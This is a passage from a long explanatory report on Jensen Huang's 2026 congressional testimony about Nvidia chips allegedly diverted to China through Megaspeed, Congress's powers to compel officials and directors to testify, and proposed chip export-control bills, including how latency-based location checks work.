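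The hearing did more damage to Huang's 2025 denial. He told senators that he first learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Teter said that Nvidia knew late that year that Commerce was checking on chips shipped to Megaspeed. So when Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of diversion, he knew that the government was looking for some at one of Nvidia's largest customers.

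Huang had said there was no evidence while the people best placed to know were still collecting it. An investigation isn't proof, and he could say he meant that Nvidia itself had found nothing, but he had not said "we have found no evidence". On 3 December he insisted, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 Key Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee Testimony*).

Huang said that chips are smuggled at some point after Nvidia sells them to computer makers, which sell machines to data centres and cloud companies. He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending chips to China, and he didn't believe that Megaspeed had diverted any. Scott replied that it was apparent to most of the committee that Megaspeed had. Huang's view is odd, because he also told the senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data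 centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### "Any customer it believed was diverting"

Huang's main defence to the senators was that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting" them to China or would divert them. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) previewed his claim that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to diverters and his promise to "get to the bottom of" the matter.

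The claim may be true, and no public evidence contradicts it. But it is also an easy claim to make truthfully, because a company that asks few questions will rarely have reason to suspect its customers. American export rules try to prevent this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

Teter's interview suggests that it took a lot to make Nvidia suspicious. When Megaspeed first applied to become a customer, neither its ownership structure nor its lack of revenue worried Nvidia. But if a new firm with little income wants billions of dollars' worth of chips, somebody else must be providing the money, and the obvious next step is to find out who. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate as many as 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

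That last answer has some merit, because a data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips, and some will be in repair or in the wrong rack. But smugglers can move chips in small lots, and a company that ignores 50 missing chips at each of a hundred sites is ignoring 5,000 in total.

Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told Huang she didn't know whether he showed "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The law can treat willful blindness as knowledge, but usually not incompetence. Huang's testimony fits either description. He said he was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are", although Nvidia had known about the federal inquiry for two years and presumably had better records of its customers than the press did.

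### Selling older chips to China

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he supported selling any AI chips to a country he agreed was a threat. He replied that American companies should be free to compete in China with older generations of their technology if the US government allowed it. Mollman and Feldman reported that Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and said his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety.

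Huang's position was close to the administration's, since Trump had approved the H200 for much the same reasons. Britt was therefore disagreeing with the president's policy as much as with Huang, though she directed her criticism at Huang. Huang's affair affects how far anyone should trust his advice on the policy, but not whether the policy is wise. Even without the affair, Nvidia's sales give him a large interest in the policy.

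Huang had gone further two days earlier, when he told the House that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the committee's guide to the transcript. The administration still refuses to let Nvidia export those chips there. His two answers are consistent if he was thinking of a time when newer chips have made Blackwell outdated. Otherwise, he gave the Senate a more cautious version of his views than he gave the House.

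### Who uses the chips?

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing power, possibly to customers with links to China's military. "Obviously they're not my customers," Huang said of the people who rent it. He called the difficulty of knowing who the end users are "a real problem for the world, for us".

This does not contradict Teter's confirmation the day before that Nvidia can see who its computer makers' customers are, because Kim was asking about those customers' own customers. For example, if a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 machines to a cloud company in Malaysia, which rents them to a start-up in Shenzhen, Nvidia can see the cloud company but may not know that the start-up exists.

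Huang's difficulty is real, but Nvidia could refuse to supply a cloud company that won't name its tenants. For licensed H200 sales, BIS already requires Nvidia to list the customers in China who will use the chips over the internet. Teter also accepted that Nvidia should not ship to a computer maker if it knew the machines were going to a cloud company that diverted chips, but that responsibility would mean more if Nvidia had to ask where the machines were going.

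### What Huang told the board about his relationships

Pete Ricketts had complained on the day of the reinstatement that Huang had not been open with Nvidia's directors. At the hearing, Ricketts asked whether Huang had misled them. Huang answered that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the directors or anyone else at the company, and that the board had not asked him about them directly until recently.

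This is a partial admission, because Huang said that he had kept quiet but not that he had given the directors a false answer. Directors can't ask about a relationship they have never heard of, so the lack of a question hardly excuses his silence. Although people's private lives are usually not their employer's business, Huang's became Nvidia's because one relationship was with an executive of a customer he knew was under federal investigation.

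The directors also have to explain their support for Huang. They had good reason to ask him about an affair from 29 October, when the New York Times published its first report, and ten days later they publicly expressed confidence in him. Huang did not say whether "recently" meant before or after that statement. If it was before, they backed him knowing about the affair, and if it was after, they backed him without having asked him about it.

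His silence also had consequences inside the company. Mast said he believed Teter had not known about the affair. In 2025 Teter talked to Alice Huang and then to BIS about her company's troubles, apparently thinking he was dealing with an ordinary customer. If he had known, he could have told Jensen Huang to stay out of the matter and asked an outside lawyer to handle it. That would have protected both Nvidia and Jensen Huang from the suspicion that the company was doing her a favour.

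Ricketts wasn't satisfied. "I don't believe a single word that you say," he told Huang, and he called for subpoenas of the directors.

### Nvidia's defence of the testimony

After the hearing, Nvidia said Huang had "made clear" that it complied with export-control laws and was strengthening its safeguards. The day before, it had said in a similar statement that Teter's testimony built on Huang's and reflected the company's wish for a strong partnership with the government.

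Neither statement addresses the differences between the two men or Huang's 2025 claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia has a reasonable case that it obeyed the law, since the Justice Department says it has no evidence otherwise. But Nvidia's own lawyers were still investigating compliance, among other subjects, when Huang testified, as the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission the next day.

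## Can Congress make officials and directors testify?

Huang declined to appear before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, but he appeared in December after Tim Scott threatened him with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records. Congress can usually make a private citizen testify. It has more trouble with officials, because it generally needs the courts or the Justice Department to help punish one who refuses. Todd Blanche, who heads that department, is one of the officials whose advice on Huang's return lawmakers want to see.

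### Letters and requests to keep records

Any member of Congress can write to an official, and the official can ignore the letter. Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote on 11 November to Howard Lutnick, Marco Rubio and Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. They asked all three to preserve their records on Nvidia and to confirm by 17 November that they had told their staff to do so. It isn't publicly known whether any of them did.

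Some of the records the senators requested could settle disputes that testimony has not. These include notes and transcripts of calls between Huang and Trump, records of the chip counts at Megaspeed's sites, and any legal analysis of whether to warn Nvidia about a suspected intelligence operation. Any such analysis would help answer John Cornyn's question about why nobody gave Huang a defensive briefing.

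A preservation request makes destroying documents riskier, though it doesn't obtain any. An official who deletes his messages after receiving one will find it hard to claim he didn't know Congress wanted them. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal reminded Lutnick on 12 November that destroying records to impede a congressional investigation can bring five years in prison under one law and 20 under another.

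The senators wrote both letters before the board reinstated Huang, and sent neither to the Justice Department or to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The letters therefore don't adequately cover what officials told the directors. But federal law already requires agencies to keep their official records, and another letter would cover what these two missed.

On 2 December, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, urged the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest involving Nvidia, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, can get its files without a subpoena and doesn't need a committee chair's permission to start. But the president can dismiss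 inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office.

### Briefings

In a briefing, officials at least have to talk, but they choose the topics and are usually not under oath. Warren and Coons asked for a briefing on the risks of the suspected Chinese operation. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said he briefed the congressional leaders in the Gang of Eight.

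Scott and Warren, the senators leading the Banking Committee's inquiry, are not in that group. They may therefore know less about Alice Huang than colleagues who are not investigating her, and those colleagues can't simply tell them. A classified briefing can also make a lawmaker less useful as a public critic, because the lawmaker has to be careful about what to say afterwards.

### How Lutnick came to accept a public hearing

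Most witnesses agree to testify before Congress, often after a threat. Scott sent separate letters to Lutnick and Huang on Thursday 12 November, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator takes aim at Trump cabinet official* (2026). Pringle's *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (2026) reported that both men faced subpoenas if they refused to testify. By the next day Lutnick had agreed to appear on 10 December, according to CBS News reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Agrees to Testify as Bessent Blames Him* (2026).

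On 1 December John Kennedy told reporters that Lutnick was no longer willing to testify, which Kennedy had learned about an hour earlier. "I would vote to subpoena him," he said, according to Hanson. Several people told Semafor that the White House had at first instructed Lutnick not to appear, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Reverses and Will Testify Before Congress* (2026). By that evening Lutnick had agreed again to testify, but with no date set.

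The committee announced a date on 2 December, but the terms had changed. Lutnick would answer questions on 17 December in a sworn, transcribed interview behind closed doors, according to *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump told reporters the same day, "I don't have to encourage him." That seems inconsistent with Semafor's report, although White House staff could have given the instruction without him.

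The plan for a closed interview lasted only a few hours. Scott called Lutnick several times that day and repeated that he was prepared to issue a subpoena, according to a source close to Scott cited by Kight (2026) in *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony*. Scott also called Katie Bailey, the new White House director of legislative affairs. Within half an hour, Lutnick posted on X, "I have nothing to hide. See you on the 17th!" He had not yet told Scott he agreed to a public hearing.

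That account comes from Scott's side and makes him look effective, but the order of events supports it. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed on 3 December that Lutnick would "voluntarily testify" in public and had committed to answering the committee's questions.

A closed interview has some advantages over a public hearing. House members had far more time with Huang in private than any senator had in public. A long closed interview might get more out of Lutnick about dates, emails and votes on Megaspeed, and the committee could publish the transcript later. Still, after Lutnick had withdrawn once, senators had good reason to want him to testify in public.

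### The committee's subpoena for Lutnick

Under the Banking Committee's rules, the chairman can issue a subpoena with the ranking member's agreement, or the committee can authorise one by majority vote, Hanson reported. That is typical of the Senate. In the House, most committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone, according to *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* by the Congressional Research Service, a non-partisan agency that advises Congress on law and policy.

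Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, did not want to rely on Lutnick's promise. During Huang's hearing on 3 December, he moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear on the 17th. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that the committee approved the motion by voice vote, with no audible opposition. As of 6 December, Lutnick was still due to appear voluntarily, so Scott had had no reason to issue the subpoena.

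Scott and Warren could have authorised the subpoena together, without a committee vote. The vote lets Scott issue it alone if Lutnick stays away, which saves time when the committee has only 17 days between the hearing and the new Congress. But Warren could not issue it herself if Scott accepted another excuse. Because senators voted by voice, there is no record of which Republicans agreed to compel a member of Trump's cabinet to testify.

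The motion covers only a failure to appear. If Lutnick appears but declines to answer, or says he does not recall, as Huang often did, the committee would have to decide separately how to respond.

### If an official ignores a subpoena

The Congressional Research Service (2021) told a House panel that an official who receives a valid subpoena is legally required to obey it unless a privilege or another legal justification excuses him. It added that without a way to enforce compliance, a subpoena would be only "a formalized request".

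The usual threat is contempt of Congress, which is a crime. Suppose Lutnick stayed away on 17 December and then ignored Scott's subpoena:

1. The Banking Committee would vote to report him to the full Senate.
2. The Senate would vote on holding him in contempt. Opponents could filibuster, in which case his critics would need 60 votes.
3. The president of the Senate would send the case to the US attorney in Washington. The vice-president holds that office, so the task would formally fall to JD Vance.
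4. The US attorney, who works for Blanche, would decide whether to ask a grand jury to indict. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison.

The law calls it the US attorney's "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long maintained that it can decline, especially when the president has told the official to withhold information. In 2019 the House held Wilbur Ross, Trump's commerce secretary, in contempt for withholding documents about the census, and the department did not prosecute him. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former Trump advisers, each served four months in prison for defying House subpoenas, but neither held office when he was subpoenaed, and the Biden Justice Department brought the cases.

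Congress can also ask a judge to order an official to comply, but this is slow. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. In February 2020 three appeals judges ruled that the House had no right to sue. The full court threw out that ruling and agreed to rehear the case (Congressional Research Service, 2020). McGahn gave a closed interview in June 2021, after a settlement and Trump's departure from office.

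A 1978 law lets the Senate sue people who defy its subpoenas, but it excludes officials acting in their official capacity unless they assert a purely personal privilege. If Lutnick refused on Trump's instructions, the Senate could not use that law against him.

In theory either chamber could send its own officers to detain a witness. Congress last did this in the 1930s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019) describes the power as "long-dormant". A chamber could revive it by changing its internal rules, but an attempt to arrest a cabinet secretary would probably end up in court within hours.

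Threats of contempt still often work. In 2023 House Republicans threatened contempt against Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and Christopher Wray, then head of the FBI, over documents each was withholding. Both agencies gave way fairly quickly. The Congressional Research Service (2023) thought the threats had contributed, though probably alongside other causes. Lutnick's retreat on 2 December looks similar, except that the chairman threatening him belonged to his own party. Officials tend to give in when refusing would do them more political harm than appearing, whether or not they would be prosecuted.

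### What officials could still keep back

Lutnick or Blanche could appear at a hearing and still not explain why the government thought Huang's return was safe, because the president could claim executive privilege. This privilege keeps certain communications confidential so that advisers can speak frankly to the president. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1974 but ordered Richard Nixon to give up his tapes for a criminal trial. An appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena from the Senate's Watergate committee for some of the same tapes, because the committee had not shown that it needed them badly enough to do its work.

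Blanche's conversation with Trump and Vance before the board voted is close to the centre of that privilege, because an attorney general was privately advising a president on a matter the president was about to act on. If Trump claimed privilege over it, senators would probably not learn what was said for a long time.

Trump has a much weaker claim over what he or Clayton then told Nvidia's board, because the directors don't work for the government. In a 1997 case over documents about a former agriculture secretary, a federal appeals court held that the White House gives up its privilege over a document it shows to outsiders, but not over related papers it kept private. By the same reasoning, Congress could learn what assurance the directors received without learning how officials arrived at it. Trump has also described his assurance on television, so he would have difficulty arguing that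 what he said there is confidential.

Lutnick could also decline to discuss the memo about Jensen and Alice Huang on 17 December because it is classified and the hearing is public. Senators could then ask for a closed session under the Banking Committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2021), but the agencies that collected the intelligence would have a large say in what he could tell them there. Both chambers have procedures for publishing classified information over a president's objection, starting in their intelligence committees, but they have hardly ever tried to use them.

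The Justice Department also has reason to refuse because it traditionally withholds files on open criminal investigations from Congress, since disclosure could alert suspects or expose witnesses. Blanche's finding rested on the investigations of Megaspeed and Super Micro, and both remain open. The concern is legitimate, but Congress may not see the evidence for "no risk" until the cases end. Blanche could help by saying whether anyone had interviewed Huang or examined his devices before the board voted, which would reveal little about either company.

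### Subpoenas for Nvidia's directors

Questioning Nvidia's directors may be the easiest way for Congress to learn what the government advised. Mollman and Feldman reported that Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas on 3 December to find out what the directors had known about Huang's relationships, and how Huang came to leave and return. Scott and Warren were both open to subpoenaing the whole board, according to Lotz and Pantazi. Under the committee's rules, the two could issue subpoenas together without a vote, but neither had announced one by 6 December.

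The directors heard the assurance themselves. They could say who gave it, whether it came in writing, whether anyone mentioned conditions, and whether they asked for it before or after deciding they wanted Huang back. They are private citizens and have no executive privilege of their own. The White House could ask them to keep officials' remarks confidential, but that request wouldn't excuse them from a subpoena.

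Classification shouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Officials may share classified material only with people cleared to see it, so unless the directors had clearances, whatever they heard should have been unclassified, and they can repeat it. If they did receive secret intelligence, they could testify about it in a closed session, and senators would want to know who had authorised the disclosure.

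A director can still refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict him of a crime. A committee can overcome that by a two-thirds vote to seek immunity, which stops prosecutors from using his testimony against him, but it would hesitate while federal investigations are under way. The directors could also say that their discussions with the lawyers running the internal investigation are confidential legal advice. Congressional committees have long argued that they don't have to accept that claim, though in practice they often negotiate. Even if a committee accepted it, the claim wouldn't cover what Trump said on the telephone.

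The questions must also serve a legitimate purpose of Congress, such as writing laws. Questions about what officials told the board about Huang and China plainly bear on export controls and security, but most questions about his marriage do not.

The Senate could sue a director who defied its subpoena under the 1978 law, because the exception for officials wouldn't cover him, or it could vote to hold him in contempt. In September 2024 it unanimously held Ralph de la Torre, then head of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt for ignoring a committee's subpoena. Blanche's department might be less willing to prosecute directors who had just done what Trump asked. But Nvidia needs export licences and a tolerable relationship with the next Congress, so its directors would probably appear if Scott and Warren insisted.

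### What Democrats can do from January

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then choose the witnesses. The new House chairs will be able to issue subpoenas without a committee vote if their committees keep the usual rules. Robert Garcia at Oversight and Gregory Meeks at Foreign Affairs could therefore demand records in the first weeks. Any subpoenas from the outgoing House will lapse, so Democrats would have to issue new ones.

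In the Senate, Warren would still need the agreement of the senior Republican or a majority vote of the Banking Committee to compel testimony. She will have a Democratic majority, so a party-line vote would be enough. The committee's 2021 rules, unless changed, require the same approval to open an investigation.

Senior Democrats have promised to use these powers. On the day of the reinstatement, Kight and colleagues reported Wyden as saying that in January they would "hold this corrupt administration accountable". Before the reinstatement, on 18 November, the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *House Democrats Cast Wide Net* (2026), reported that House Democrats were preparing to investigate the administration, Trump's family and Lutnick's role in Nvidia policy.

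That day Meeks, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California began asking whether Lutnick's family finances had influenced him, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove Probe Whether Lutnick’s Family Finances Shaped* (2026). Stanciuc, citing CNBC, reported that they want to know whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, affected his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry is not evidence that they did. Because Cantor is a private firm, Democrats could subpoena its records without a fight over executive privilege.

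House Democrats will have a harder time getting the officials to testify. In 2019, after Democrats last took the House, Trump said, "We're fighting all the subpoenas." He could again tell aides to refuse, claim privilege over Blanche's advice and rely on the Justice Department not to prosecute. House Democrats could sue, but the case might easily outlast the two-year Congress. They could not force Blanche to indict anyone, open a counterintelligence inquiry into Huang, or declassify what the agencies know about Alice Huang.

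Their best leverage is withholding what Trump wants from Congress. The Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees until it receives documents, and both chambers can use the annual spending bills to pressure the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2019 that Congress could automatically withhold money from an agency whose officials it holds in contempt, or create an independent office to prosecute them. It warned that some such proposals might raise constitutional problems. Either change would probably need a new law, which Trump could veto.

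## What export-control laws did the critics call for?

Several lawmakers who attacked Huang's return also wanted to change the law. On 23 November, Tom Cotton urged Congress to pass his Chip Security Act, a bill against diversion. Hakeem Jeffries asked for "ironclad export control legislation" in the annual defence bill, Kight and colleagues reported, and Kevin Cramer called for the strictest possible controls. Ten days later, Cotton's bill and two others were close to being added to the defence bill. Congress had all three bills months before the public heard of Alice Huang, so nobody wrote them in response to this affair.

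### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-leader, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Its sponsors have since softened it. The Senate text on the U.S. Congress website gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make chipmakers fit every covered chip with a way to verify its location. Huizenga's June 2026 version, offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, allows a year and a wider choice of methods (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

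The June version covers AI chips for data centres, and computers containing them, once they leave the United States. After the bill became law, the commerce secretary would have to:

1. report to Congress within 210 days on which checks would work and what they would cost;
2. propose rules within 270 days;
3. issue final rules within a year, requiring a reliable way to tell whether an exported chip has gone illegally to China or another country under a US arms embargo.

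News reports usually call this tracking, but the secretary could choose methods that aren't electronic, such as regular inspections of the buyer's site or signed statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Electronic location checks are also permitted. The rules could differ by region and by company, so a data centre in Malaysia might face stricter checks than one in Norway.

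The versions differ most on when a company must report problems to the government. An amendment that Huizenga drafted in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require every export licence holder to do so. According to PolicyRisk's summary, licence holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

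The June version lets the secretary require reports but doesn't oblige him to. If he did, companies would have to report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix any fault. This is stricter than requiring reports only when a company has credible information of smuggling, because a company that asks few questions may never have such information, but it could hardly overlook a thousand chips that had stopped responding to checks. The reporting requirement would be much more useful if Congress made it compulsory again.

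### Where the bill stood in early December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 and sent it to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast said that if the United States exports advanced chips, it must be sure China's military won't get them, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

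In the Senate, its supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it has a far better chance of passing than one that needs its own vote. By mid-July, senior senators had put the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act into a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

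In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate version that had passed only in committee. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a joint version and agreed to include all three chip measures. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

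Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had never before signalled support for the bills. The affair probably helped persuade him, since he was about to question Huang about smuggling on national television. But the leaders had agreed without him, and most of the work had been done months earlier.

Banks later said the hearing had "made the case" for passing the legislation now, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He also said over 60 per cent of Americans oppose sending China the best chips. The survey he cited found 57 per cent in favour of strict limits and 36 per cent against. The higher figure, 64 per cent, came from a question about whether policy should put security ahead of sales.

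On 6 December Banks was still urging the Senate to vote. Both chambers have to pass the joint version and Trump has to sign it by early January, or the three bills lapse. However, Elizabeth Warren supports all three and will be running Scott's committee by then.

### How a chip's replies reveal its location

The most demanding method in the Chip Security Act is an electronic check. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

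greatest possible distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the message has to go out and come back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a query to a chip that is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds over any connection.

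A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, which includes both Shanghai and the data centre in Malaysia. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add delay. The check can quickly confirm that an honest customer's chip is where it should be, but proving that a customer is lying requires other evidence. Landmarks in several cities would narrow down the chip's location.

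A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but making it look closer is harder. To do that, he could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shanghai. Engineers can defeat this by having the chip sign each reply with a secret code that never leaves it. The computer in Malaysia would then have to pass every message to Shanghai and wait for the answer, and the delay would show that the chip isn't in Malaysia. The check fails if someone copies the code.

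Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a slight network delay is enough to spoil the estimate. At that accuracy, the method can't distinguish a data centre from a warehouse across town, and a chip in a box can't reply at all because it has no power.

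The check also can't reveal who is using the chip. A processor in Malaysia will report its location correctly even if a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. Identifying the renter takes a different kind of rule that requires the cloud company to identify its customers.

### Nvidia's own tracking system

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already works in much this way. It checks whether chips are at authorised sites by using the time their messages take and other data sent back by servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software. The rule seems to be aimed at customers like Megaspeed.

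In early November, before Huang resigned, Nvidia was already reportedly requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to join a monitoring programme to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Nvidia's new requirement could help, and it could take effect long before any rule that Commerce writes under the Chip Security Act. But Nvidia gave no starting date. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, which is small compared with Nvidia's sales. At $40,000 a chip, Megaspeed's $4.8 billion would have bought 120,000. Nvidia could also drop the requirement at any time, whereas breaking a rule under the Act would violate export law. The Act would apply to every company that designs such chips, including AMD.

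The other weakness is that Nvidia would be checking on its own customers. Faisal reports that the US government could use the software's data in audits, which would help if auditors can see the raw records. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board. Since the directors have said that Huang failed to keep them informed, the compliance chief will need to be able to go to the board without asking him.

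### The two bills travelling with it

Banks's AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. The administration already refuses to license these chips, and *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as putting Trump's own restrictions into law. The ban would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind, as he did on the H20 and the H200.

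The Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Of the measures in the package, this comes closest to addressing Don Bacon's question about who had approved the sales to China. If it had been law a year ago, Congress could have objected to the H200 licences before any chips left, but it might not have stopped them. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to overturn such a decision by the executive only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Trump wanted the sales, and if he had vetoed the measure, the critics would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

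Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed language in the same bill on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Location checks do not cover this remote use.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, and the Huang affair has no bearing on it. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered the House committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would give allied countries 150 days to match American limits on selling such machines to China and restrict sales by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so that companies could service them with American permission.

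At the hearing, Warren summed up the package as no chips to China, no equipment to make them, and "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". That goes further than the bills, which would still allow H200 licences. Cramer's strictest possible controls would presumably end those licences. The Chip Security Act also doesn't require tags.

### The objections, and how good they are

The chip industry doubts that tracking will work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical safeguards, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's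 Doubts*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked whether he was right. But its announcement on 30 November gives him a good deal of support, because a company that orders its customers to use location software can't easily maintain that such software is infeasible. The association's argument about scale is stronger, since nobody has yet run these checks on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat them.

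Concern about cost is fair, but nobody can measure the cost until Commerce chooses a method. Software checks may be cheap once they exist, but sending inspectors to every foreign data centre would be expensive. The June version requires Commerce to estimate the costs first. The secretary could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they put too heavy a burden on American companies and foreign rivals were selling enough untracked chips to matter.

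Security flaws are potentially more serious. Hackers will try to break into software that can report on a chip from outside. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers. Huizenga's June text meets much of this objection because it doesn't direct Commerce to demand kill switches, hardware changes or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's defences. But that wording doesn't prohibit such demands, and a worried customer might want it to.

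Foreign customers may not believe any such promise. China has already accused Nvidia of putting kill switches and tracking hardware in its chips, which Nvidia denies. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* suggests that a legal duty to track the chips could put Chinese buyers off altogether. Most of the bill's supporters would accept that, but they would mind losing buyers in friendly countries. Huang conceded on 3 December that some of those buyers might refuse Fleet Intelligence. The June version lets Commerce make tracking attractive by recommending looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the checks.

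The objection about lost sales applies mainly to the AI Overwatch Act. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip measures in the defence bill. Yet the ban would cost Nvidia little at first. Faisal reports that Nvidia already can't sell Blackwell chips to China and has stopped selling licensed H200s there, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML has more to lose from the MATCH Act, since it expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

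In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Nvidia's position may have shifted since the affair began. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose Banks's similar earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia had lobbied, with the White House's support, to keep that bill out of last year's defence bill. Whether the White House will help Nvidia again matters more than what Huang now says, and in July the administration had taken no public position on the three bills.

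### Would the bills have caught Megaspeed?

The Chip Security Act could not have caught Megaspeed in time. The company began its large purchases in June 2024. Because the rules would take a year to write, the act would have had to become law by June 2023, almost two years before it was introduced.

The proposed rules would have helped most with the chips that reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre project. If those chips were online, they could not have responded to a landmark server in Singapore quickly enough to appear to be in Malaysia. Disconnecting them would have stopped the responses, and a compulsory reporting rule would have required Nvidia to tell BIS. Huang would also have had stronger evidence than a count of Megaspeed's chips.

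The boxed chips that an official found in Malaysia in about 2024 are a harder case. They too would have sent no signal, but neither do new chips waiting for electricians to finish a building. BIS would have received a report and sent somebody to look, which is roughly what it did anyway.

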